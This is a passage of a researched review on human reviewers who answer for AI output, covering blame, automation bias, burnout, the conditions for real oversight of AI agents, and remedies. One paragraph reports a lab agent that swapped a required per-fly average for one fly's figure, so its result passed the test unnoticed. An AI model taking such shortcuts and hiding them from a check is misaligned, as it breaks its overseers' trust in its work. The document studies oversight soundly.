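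The sorters gained status by learning what the machines' output meant, which is a sounder basis for status than a score nobody can interpret. But better explanations were not always correct. Managers sometimes used them to reject complaints and refuse refunds, and the researchers did not interview the buyers who had complained.

Mayer and colleagues think repeated contact explains the difference. The sorters and recruiters kept meeting the people they had failed to convince, while the loan consultants rarely did. This is plausible, but the three companies differed in other ways. The sorters had images to study, for instance, while the consultants had only bullet points. All three systems made predictions from data, and workers might behave differently with a chatbot that can produce a fluent explanation on request.

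### Passing the work on

Some workers can also ask for a second opinion. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers do this more often when their company treats AI as a colleague. They surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom said their organisation already listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow.

The experiment's final sample had 813 of these managers. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and the others reviewed job descriptions. The researchers told them, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The documents were otherwise identical.

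Managers could then request an additional review. Nearly all of them did when it was free, so in the main test their choice affected how much money they received. They earned a reward if they requested a review after catching fewer than half of the errors, and paid a penalty if they requested one after catching most of them.

Calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes across the whole sample. Effects appeared among managers whose employers already listed AI agents on their organisation charts.

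| Outcome | All managers, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Managers with AI on the chart, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy, out of 100 | 48 | −0.4 | 44 | −6.9 |
| Asked for another review despite the possible penalty | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
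| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their flags that were correct. The score fell by about 16% in the second group. These managers did not react the same way to the human employee's work, so the effect does not seem to come from delegation in general.

Passing the work on was often sensible. Even with the "AI tool" label, managers in this group caught only 37% of the errors on average, so many of them stood to earn the reward by asking for help. With the "AI employee" label, their requests for help matched their performance better, by about 17 percentage points. A bad review is less dangerous if the manager asks for another one instead of signing off. But the experiment had no second reviewer, so it cannot show whether the extra review would have made up for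 the weaker first one.

Some later accounts make the result sound more general than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says managers found 18% fewer errors when an AI was presented as an employee, but doesn't mention that this came from a subgroup. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026) describes a newer version of the paper, which puts the fall at 17% and calls the behaviour a "hot potato" effect. Heil also notes that this subgroup was not the main one the researchers had planned to compare. If 23% of the final sample belonged to it, it had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each label, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

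The managers in this experiment held themselves less responsible when the AI had a job title. In the bank scenarios that Nyilasy and colleagues tested, however, observers held an employee more responsible when the employee's teammate was an AI. The two studies asked different questions, but together they suggest that a manager who signs a document could feel less responsible for it than others will consider them if it turns out to be wrong. Asking for another review offers some protection because it shows that the manager did not approve the work alone, but the last reviewer in the chain cannot do this.

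### What the organisation finds out

The fieldwork directly supports the claim that customers get false reasons, since consultants and seed sorters admitted giving them. It also supports fairly well the claim that there is no channel for exceptions. American branch managers complained about this, and the German system had no field for additional information.

It is much less certain that workers also fail to report errors to management. None of these studies compared the number of errors workers noticed with the number they reported. A consultant who tells a customer that inflation caused a refusal has little reason to tell head office that the refusal made no sense. But consultants can hide their confusion from customers and still complain to a manager, and they spoke freely enough to researchers.

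Workers may also solve a problem among themselves without telling the people who run the system. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) describes employees who asked an AI assistant human resources questions and, when unsure, moved between it, older systems, documents and colleagues. It argues that responsibility for accuracy falls on employees when the organisation has no clear procedure for raising problems. If a colleague supplies the right answer, the employee avoids a mistake, but the assistant may give the same wrong answer to the next person.

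*HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and AI, says that unclear responsibility leads teams to avoid blame instead of learning from mistakes. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend safe ways to report near misses, but their experiments did not test whether these would increase reporting. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows how often organisations fail to learn.

The three companies that Mayer and colleagues studied suggest that workers' behavior depends on who receives the explanation. The seed sorters and recruiters changed what they did because colleagues with influence kept complaining. The bank's customers had no such influence, and some went elsewhere. The bank's default rate improved, but it counts only people who received a loan, so it would exclude both the customers who left and any reliable ones whom the system wrongly refused.

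## What does answering for AI do to workers' wellbeing?

Some workers who answer for AI output say it is unpleasant, and people who oversee AI closely report more fatigue. Nobody has yet shown how much of this comes from the prospect of blame and how much from the workload. But research on other kinds of work gives good reason to expect harm when people have too much to do and little control over it, like the reviewer with 400 drafts a day.

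### High demands and little control

The sociologist Robert Karasek's demand–control model, published in 1979, predicts that demanding work causes the most strain when people have little control over it. By control, Karasek meant the authority to make decisions and the chance to use one's skills. In national surveys from Sweden and the United States, he found the most exhaustion and depression among workers with high demands and little control.

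| | Little control | Much control |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | High strain: a reviewer with 63 seconds for each draft | Active: a busy doctor who can reject AI advice and has time to do so |
| Low demands | Passive: a clerk who passes on a few AI decisions a day and cannot change them | Low strain: an editor with a few AI drafts and a free hand |

AI can reduce both kinds of control. The experienced loan consultants at the German bank, for example, lost the authority to decide on loans, along with most of the work that had required their judgement.

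A later review of 83 studies, published by Jan Häusser and colleagues in 2010, supports part of the model. High demands and low control each tended to go with worse wellbeing, but there was much weaker evidence that control protects people from the effects of high demands. More authority would therefore probably help an overloaded reviewer, but it would not make up for the overload.

In 2017 Ida Madsen and colleagues pooled studies that followed workers over time. In the published studies, workers with high demands and little control were 77% more likely than others to develop clinical depression. In a larger set of unpublished data, they were only 27% more likely to develop it. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because striking results are easier to publish. At that rate, if 40 in every 1,000 other workers developed depression, about 51 in every 1,000 of these workers would.

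Karasek's model does not include blame. It predicts that a nominal reviewer will suffer even if nobody ever holds them responsible for an error.

### Second victims

A reviewer may cope with the job for years until an error they approved hurts someone. In 2000 the physician Albert Wu described how colleagues quickly judged a young doctor incompetent after he overlooked signs of a dangerous heart condition on an electrocardiogram. Wu called clinicians in this position "second victims", the patient being the first. In 2020 Isolde Busch and colleagues pooled 18 studies of such clinicians and estimated that 81% had troubling memories and 76% felt anxious. Distressed clinicians may have been more willing to take part, which would make these figures too high.

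In their paper on liability sinks, Lawton and colleagues warn that the consequences for clinicians can include post-traumatic stress disorder and suicide. They add that clinicians often feel responsible even when their organisation is at fault. Many cope by learning from an incident and changing how they work, but this is hard if nobody understands why the AI made its mistake.

Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to suffer more after an AI error than after their own, because they may learn less from it. Suppose a doctor starts a patient on insulin and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low. If the doctor had misread a test result, she could decide to check such results twice in future, but if she had followed an AI recommendation that nobody can explain, she may learn only to distrust the software.

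They offer no data for this prediction, and the opposite is possible. The doctor might forgive herself more easily for an error that no colleague could have spotted, especially if the investigators say so. The research on second victims may also apply less to office workers, who often never meet the people their mistakes affect.

### What clinicians say about being held responsible

The most direct evidence on blame comes from *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a study of 21 clinicians in Britain's National Health Service. The clinicians held mock consultations with actors about whether to start insulin or have a caesarean. The researchers had written the AI's advice beforehand, and some of it contradicted clinical guidance. The foundation of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims, funded the research.

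Every clinician said they would be liable if a patient was harmed. One said they would not risk their medical registration on the tool's statistics. Another, who disagreed with a recommendation, felt "a bit guilty" for perhaps not knowing better and called the experience "unpleasant". A third said the AI "made me second guess myself quite a lot".

In one version of the consultation, the AI and the patient had already agreed on a treatment, and the clinician could approve it without seeing the patient. Every clinician who tried it asked to see the patient anyway. They protected the patient and themselves by doing the work the AI was supposed to save. A reviewer with hundreds of cases a day could not do the same.

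The clinicians generally preferred a version of the AI that gave them relevant facts and risks but no recommendation. Several said that seeing the numbers made them more confident, and one found it reassuring that the tool might catch something they had missed.

The study shows that clinicians expect to take the blame, but it does not show that this expectation damages their health. It used interviews and did not report results from a stress scale. Much of the discomfort arose when a case was unfamiliar or the AI seemed wrong, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from fear of liability.

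Clinicians may also expect more blame than their colleagues would give them. When outside clinicians read transcripts of the consultations and considered who would be responsible for any harm, they named the clinician in 45% of their answers. In others, they named the hospital or said it would depend on the harm. However, responsibility is broader than liability, so the two groups answered slightly different questions.

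Radiologists are more divided over who would be liable. *Radiologist burnout*, a research review by Parikh and Lexa (2026), cites a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In a separate survey of breast-imaging specialists, more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. That survey was about lawsuits in general, so it does not show whether AI adds to the fear.

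### The "no-win" argument

A March 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, by a team from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin, argues that AI puts doctors in an impossible position, because they must know when to trust the software and when to overrule it, and may be blamed if they get either wrong. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* (2025) calls this a "no-win" scenario. The team warns that it could lead to more burnout and more errors. They want hospitals to provide training and feedback instead of leaving each doctor to work out how far to trust the AI.

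Medical Economics calls the article a study, but the researchers predicted burnout and did not measure it. Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* more accurately describes it as a brief in which they "predict" how society will assign liability. The doubts clinicians expressed in the mock consultations make the argument plausible.

However, "no-win" may be too strong. The mock-jury research on radiologists suggests that agreeing with the software is legally safer for the doctor, even when it is worse for the patient.

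### The strain of checking AI output

Two surveys from 2026 measured the strain of working with AI, but neither reported whether workers feared blame for its mistakes.

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on using AI, and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers and published the results in Harvard Business Review in March 2026. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users said they had at some point had what the researchers call "brain fry", which is mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. Some described a buzzing feeling, headaches or trouble concentrating.

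This question does not separate checking AI output from using AI a lot. It also relies on people to judge what caused their fatigue. Someone who had one bad afternoon could answer yes, as could someone who is exhausted every day.

The survey's better evidence on oversight comes from comparing workers. CHRO Association's *Patterns in AI Use* reports that work requiring close oversight of AI took up to 14% more mental effort and was associated with 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, presents the survey as evidence that AI is making workers more exhausted, but this comparison cannot establish that, because people in demanding jobs may have more AI to oversee.

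Differences between occupations do not suggest that fear of blame is the main cause of brain fry. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that it was most common in marketing, at 26%. Legal staff reported some of the lowest levels of mental fatigue, although courts regularly punish lawyers for AI errors. However, the survey may have included too few legal staff to support a conclusion, and they may have had less AI output to oversee.

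The larger survey comes from Glean, a company that sells AI software to businesses. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who did most of their work on computers. They reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which the researchers call "botsitting". This included 2.3 hours giving the AI information it lacked, 2.2 hours supervising its output and 1.7 hours fixing its mistakes.

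Fixing mistakes seemed to be the most tiring of these tasks. Workers were 40% more likely to say that AI wore them out for every additional 10% of their AI time they spent fixing mistakes. The figure was 25% for supplying information and roughly 10% for supervising output. A reviewer who only approves or rejects drafts might therefore find the work less tiring than a colleague who has to fix them.

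Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* found that people who spent at least 40% of their AI time botsitting were 73% more likely than others to be looking for another job. Workers whose AI tools could not reach the information they needed were more likely to feel worn out (50% compared with 18%). Glean has a commercial interest in this second result because its product gives AI access to company information. Poor management could also explain the result, since a badly run company may have both poor AI tools and tired staff.

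In the survey, 28% of workers admitted blaming AI for a mistake of their own. Workers who have formally approved the AI's output may find this harder to do.

### Burnout among radiologists

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists in 1,143 Chinese hospitals between May and October 2023 for *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, the largest study of AI and burnout. They asked the radiologists how often they had used AI to interpret images in the past year, and compared those who answered "regularly" or "consistently" with the rest. A standard 22-item questionnaire measured burnout through emotional exhaustion and depersonalisation (a detached or cynical attitude towards patients).

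Burnout affected 42.9% of the radiologists who regularly used AI and 37.3% of the others. But the AI users also worked longer hours and read more images, typically 131 a day versus 100. When the researchers weighted the groups to make them similar in workload and other respects, the gap narrowed to 40.9% versus 38.6%. The odds of burnout were still 20% higher for AI users. The difference was mainly in emotional exhaustion, and it was larger among radiologists who had heavy workloads or disliked AI.

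Liu and colleagues cannot show that AI caused the extra burnout, because they surveyed everyone only once. Hospitals under pressure may be more likely to buy AI, and exhausted radiologists may rely on it more. Weighting cannot remove differences the researchers did not measure.

The survey results also give little support to the idea that AI users were burnt out because they had less control. After weighting, 56.1% of AI users and 55.7% of the others felt that their opinions counted at work, and about 78% of each group said they had autonomy. The survey did not measure fear of blame, so that fear could explain some of the remaining gap or none of it.

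In another Chinese study, Fang and colleagues surveyed radiologists and imaging technicians from 68 public hospitals and found the opposite relationship. Radiologists who had used AI for longer had less burnout. Parikh and Lexa suggest that differences in how long people had used AI may partly explain the conflicting results. Experience might make AI less tiring, or the people who found it most tiring might have stopped using it. Parikh and Lexa conclude that the evidence does not settle whether AI increases or reduces burnout among radiologists.

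### When AI makes the job easier

The best evidence that AI can reduce burnout comes from ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In a 2025 study of 263 clinicians at six American health systems, Kristine Olson and colleagues found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from novelty or from clinicians expecting to feel better.

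Two randomised trials published the same year also found improvements. At the University of California, Los Angeles, Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. Burnout scores improved modestly with the scribes. Majid Afshar and colleagues found less exhaustion and disengagement in a trial of 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system. Participants in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers.

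Doctors still answer for the notes an AI scribe drafts, but they were present at the consultation, so they can check the draft against their memory. The scribe also takes over paperwork that many doctors dislike and leaves the diagnosis to them. Clinicians who volunteer to try a scribe are probably keener on it than staff whose employer imposes one.

The Boston Consulting Group survey only partly fits this pattern. Workers who used AI for routine tasks had less burnout but no less mental fatigue, according to the CHRO Association. Even so, the scribe trials suggest that people can answer for AI output without suffering if they know the facts and the AI removes more work than it creates.

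### Separating blame from workload

None of these studies separates the effect of blame from that of workload.

| Evidence | Blame for AI errors | Workload | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock consultations with NHS clinicians | Asked who would be liable | Not measured | Comments in interviews |
| Boston Consulting Group survey | Not reported | Amount of AI oversight | Fatigue, overload and burnout |
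| Hinds and colleagues | Asked whether workers had blamed the AI | Hours spent on AI | Feeling worn out |
| Liu and colleagues | Not measured | Hours and images | Burnout questionnaire |
| Trials of AI scribes | Not varied | Time spent on notes | Burnout questionnaires |

A study could separate the effects of review time and personal accountability by randomly varying both. An insurer could give some reviewers six minutes for each AI-drafted letter and others one minute. Within each group, it could trace missed errors to half of the reviewers by name and count them in appraisals, and record the other half's errors without names. All the reviewers would work the same hours with the same AI and have the same authority to reject a letter. Researchers would measure their burnout and sleep before the study and for several months afterwards.

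If the named reviewers did worse even with six minutes, blame would be harmful in itself. If they did worse only with one minute, the harm would come from answering for work they had no time to check, as an accountability sink does. If naming made no difference with either amount of time, workload would be the more likely problem.

Such a study would need about 350 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest average effect of blame (0.3 standard deviations). It would need about 1,400 to have the same chance of detecting an equally large difference between blame's effect at one minute and its effect at six minutes.

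Few employers would agree to an experiment that threatened people's appraisals over checks they cannot do, and it would be hard to justify. An employer that already punishes individual reviewers could instead stop doing so in one office at a time, in random order, while keeping everyone's workload the same. Researchers could then compare the offices where punishment had ended with those where it had not, and no reviewer would face more blame than before.

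## When is a human reviewer a real safeguard?

A human reviewer is a real safeguard when they can find errors and stop them from taking effect. Having to answer for the result may then make them more careful. Defenders of named sign-off argue that someone must answer for AI output, and that a person who expects to do so will read it more closely. Gerland said much the same of German newspaper editors in 1889, and later experiments partly support him.

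### Does answering for the work make people more careful?

The classic experiments used a simple flight simulator. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA on work from the 1990s, describes 80 students who tracked a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

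Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84, because the aid was usually right.

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability with the same kind of task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Those who had to answer for something narrower, such as how well they tracked the target, did not improve in this way.

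Accountability has had less clear effects on professionals. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an automated aid. Those whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, except when the researchers held them accountable.

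In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person cares about accuracy and about how the decision was made. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that most workers do know their audience, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. A reviewer whose manager plainly wants the queue cleared already knows the manager's views, so having to answer to that manager is less likely to encourage careful review.

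Accountability could help Skitka's students because they could catch the aid's mistake with one look at the gauges, which were always accurate. But accountability cannot give a hurried reviewer more time, or access to a patient record or source document that the software does not display.

A more recent experiment used a language model and asked people, without threatening them, to explain their decisions. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 students at an American university eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving their own research proposals. Four suggestions were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Half the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the others also had to write a short reason.

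Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the others accepted 65%. The two groups accepted similar shares of the sound suggestions (86% and 81%, respectively). The students' answers were anonymous, so nobody could punish them for a bad decision, but they knew a class discussion would follow. This suggests that the useful part of accountability may be having to explain a decision, which an employer can ask for without threatening anyone.

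Explaining decisions takes time. Among students who did not simply accept all eight suggestions, the typical student spent 297 seconds on them when reasons were compulsory and 121 seconds when reasons were not. Many of the reasons were empty ("worth adding"), and some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. An employer who requires reasons but allows no extra time should expect many empty ones.

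Having to defend a disagreement can also make a reviewer more likely to agree with the AI. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, first without AI and then with made-up AI results. Eight of the results wrongly described a healthy patient as abnormal. The radiologists recommended a needless scan for these patients in 51.4% of readings without AI, in 80.5% when they believed the AI result would be deleted, and in 86.0% when they believed it would stay on the patient's file.

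The last difference comes from five radiologists and amounts to about two readings in 40, so it is weak evidence. It fits the expectation in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (2026) that clinicians who worry about defending a decision may defer more to AI. Rewarding accuracy also has limits. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that this reluctance persisted even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. A registered experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, directly varies accountability for AI errors, but it is due to run until December 2027.

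### Four conditions for oversight

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report for the research institute Data & Society, set out what a person needs in order to oversee an AI agent:

- **Knowledge:** they understand what the system can do, where it tends to fail and how its controls work.
- **Observation:** they can see and interpret what it did, including the intermediate steps.
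- **Control:** they can limit its tools and data, require approval for certain actions and forbid others.
- **Timely intervention:** they can pause, correct, reverse or shut down its work before an error spreads.

The fourth condition depends on the other three, since a reviewer who cannot tell when to pause the agent will not benefit from a pause button. Passi and Singh found that builders nevertheless focus on intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

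Fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why reviewing only the final output may not be enough. Scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the laboratory's test, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps.

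Examining every step can defeat the purpose of using an agent. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few well-chosen cues. One scientist, for example, checked an agent's work with a plot of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. But the plot could still look right if the agent had attached every label to the wrong video frame.

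*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides some evidence for the knowledge condition. In three experiments set in a medical context, warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI on people's decisions. Nobody has tested whether workplaces that meet all four conditions catch more errors. The laboratory's scientists were also studying agents' failures, so looking for them was their job rather than an extra task left until last.

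The four conditions leave out the freedom an employee needs to disagree without suffering for it. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, comes closer to including this by listing independence alongside knowledge, authority, time and information.

### Checking whether review is real

An organisation or inspector can test most of this with ordinary working records and a few experiments. The easiest check is how long reviewers spend on each item. A very short time, such as the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna, proves that review failed. A long time may only mean that someone opened a document and went to lunch, and more people will do this if the employer sets a minimum. A fairer benchmark is the time a competent colleague needs to check a sample of the same items properly.

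Override rates are harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers reject 0.6% of drafts. It could be that 3% contain errors and reviewers catch only a fifth of them, which is a serious problem. The rate would be the same if 0.75% contained errors and reviewers caught four fifths of them, in which case the review may be working well. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because the AI may be poor or the reviewer may distrust good advice.

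*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. It describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. Such similar averages could mean that nobody changed their mind, or that new mistakes cancelled out the corrections. Recording an independent first decision takes extra time, so most organisations could do it only for a sample of cases.

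An organisation can directly measure what share of mistakes a reviewer catches by planting errors in the work they review. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. The organisation can alter correct AI output, which is easy but may produce errors that look artificial. It can also reuse real AI mistakes, which look natural, though there may be too few of them. If reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors, their scores will be too high.

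Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. The tests should continue for months, because attention may fade as people get used to the system. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* also calls for testing whether people still notice failures after repeated exposure.

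An inspector could find out what happens to reviewers who often reject AI output by comparing their appraisals, workloads and later assignments with their colleagues'. The inspector could also check whether rejected items still count towards the day's target. Finding no punishments is only weak evidence that reviewers can safely refuse, since perhaps nobody has dared to. Interviews without the employer present may reveal more.

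The last thing to check is who can stop the system. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun or contest a result. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a system can record a reviewer's rejection and still be able to carry out the action. An inspector can test this by having someone reject a harmless item and seeing whether it goes through. A successful drill does not prove that the same employee would stop the system when doing so would cost the company a lot of money.

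In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) proposes requiring such evidence before a system goes into use. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that its planned human oversight works, and the public would then review both arguments. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of the inspector.

### What each remedy changes

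An organisation that fails these checks has several options, and they solve different problems.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the volume | Time for each item | Missing information, fear of refusing |
| Let AI inform instead of recommend | The person's part in the decision | Too many cases |
| Indemnify employees | Who pays | Dismissal and professional discipline |
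| Share liability with deployers and developers | Companies' incentives | The reviewer's working day, at least at first |
| Report incidents without automatic blame | What the organisation learns | Errors that nobody notices |
| Remove the reviewer | Who answers to the public | The AI's errors |

Limiting the volume of work deals directly with the shortage of reviewing time. For institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices, Naito proposes scoring each submission by things that are easy to count, such as its pages, claims and references. The institution would cap the total it admits for review and make the excess wait. Reviewers wouldn't have to spend time judging the content of submissions to decide which to admit.

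In 2026, the preprint server arXiv adopted a simpler limit of two submissions per person a month. In Naito's simulations, the scoring system delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving review capacity alone. That advantage disappeared in most of the simulations if the system's effect faded within about six years, and the growth rates were assumptions. Making people wait also delays good submissions, and people with enough money can pay to get around the obstacles. An employer can produce less, but the office that cuts its output from 400 drafts a day to 70 gives up the value of the other 330, so few employers will do it without pressure.

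AI that informs a decision gives the person more to do than approve or reject. Lawton and colleagues describe a diabetes system that would predict a patient's blood test results or risk of a heart attack under each treatment, without recommending one, and leave the doctor and patient to decide together. In a more advanced version, the AI would also talk to the patient and discuss the case with the doctor. Lawton and colleagues argue that this resembles the doctor's usual work of weighing advice from several colleagues, which makes it fairer to hold the doctor liable.

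The NHS clinicians in the later mock consultations generally preferred a version without a recommendation. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* also supports leaving it out, because a loan officer who gets used to following recommendations may struggle with an unusual case that the AI does not flag. But it adds that direct instructions can be essential when speed matters more than reflection. A version without one also needs time for a real decision, so it suits a consultation much better than a queue of 400 drafts. Its predictions can also be wrong in ways the doctor cannot see.

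Indemnity means that the employer covers what an employee would otherwise have to pay. California already requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. German courts protect employees who were only slightly careless, divide the loss in cases of ordinary carelessness, and usually make grossly negligent employees pay. The main objection is that people who cannot lose money may take less care, but employers so rarely recover damages from employees that indemnity would remove little deterrence. For the same reason, it would help most employees only a little, since they are more likely to lose a job or a licence than to pay damages. It would matter more to freelancers, whose contracts may require them to cover the client's losses.

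Sharing liability gives companies a reason to prevent errors, but the result depends on which company pays. In the office with 400 drafts, the firm gains from hiring five more reviewers only if it bears more than about 44% of the harm. If it bears 50% and a new rule moves a fifth of that to the AI's developer, the firm's share falls to 40% and it no longer gains from hiring them. The developer now has more reason to improve the system, but the one reviewer is no better off until it does.

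Lawton and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and software companies to pool the risk through insurance. Patients' compensation would then not depend entirely on one doctor being at fault. However, members could have less incentive to take care unless their premiums reflected how safely they worked.

Aviation has the longest experience of reporting without automatic blame. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved an accident or a crime. After Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Those figures measure willingness to report rather than safety, but organisations need staff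 to disclose problems before they can correct them.

For AI agents, Passi and Singh recommend that organisations define incidents in advance, including cases where the agent used the wrong method even if its answer looked right, and that vendor contracts guarantee access to the relevant logs. No-blame reporting systems usually still allow punishment for recklessness, because someone harmed by an error may feel that a no-blame report excuses everyone involved. These systems also depend on someone noticing the error, so they cannot make up for a reviewer who has no time to read the work.

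When the review achieves nothing, the most candid option is to remove the reviewer. The company is then directly responsible for the AI's output, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, applies a similar idea to driving. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally responsible for how it drives, and a company is responsible instead. The person must still take over when the car signals them to, but the car must give them enough time to do so.

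Removing the reviewer lets more errors through even when the review is poor, since the office's hurried reviewer still catches 2.4 errors a day. Some laws also forbid it, including California's rule for health insurers. And it helps customers only if they can reach someone with the power to correct a mistake. Otherwise, the company has replaced an employee who takes the blame with an accountability sink in Davies's sense.

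### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Removing the reviewer may even reduce errors if the AI is usually the better judge. Let p be the share of outputs that the AI gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, review reduces errors only when

p × d > (1 − p) × f.

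In the office with 400 drafts, 12 contain errors and the hurried reviewer corrects 2.4 of them. If the same reviewer introduces an error into 1% of the 388 good drafts, that adds 3.9 errors, so the office would do better without the review. With six minutes for each draft, reviewers would correct 9.6 errors and could introduce errors into up to about 2.5% of the good drafts before doing more harm than good. As the AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more good drafts that they could make worse.

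In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. But individuals vary widely. In a 2023 study of American bail decisions, Victoria Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. An organisation that measured the results of overrides could keep the reviewers who improve on the algorithm and stop relying on those who don't.

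Human reviewers are most useful when they have information the AI lacks. At an American child-welfare agency, staff were less likely to follow a risk score when the tool had calculated it wrongly, even though overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. The American bank branch managers who knew why a customer had gone bankrupt had the same kind of advantage but few ways to use it.

An AI's high average accuracy is not enough to show that people should stop checking its work. Naito argues that when errors do severe or irreversible harm, the number of failures matters more than the rate, and a more accurate AI can cause more failures if it handles many more cases.

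The office could instead let the AI handle ordinary cases and have people deal with exceptions and appeals. If 12 of its 400 daily recipients appealed, one reviewer could spend 35 minutes on each case, enough time to read the file and speak to the person affected. If the reviewer could also reverse the result, they would be answering for their own judgement.

Appeals miss many errors, though. People do not complain about mistakes in their favour, and many who are wrongly refused never learn why or are too ill or busy to object. An organisation that depends on appeals therefore also needs to check a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed. If the office's reviewer spent 20 minutes on each appeal, they would still have time to check 30 other drafts properly every day.
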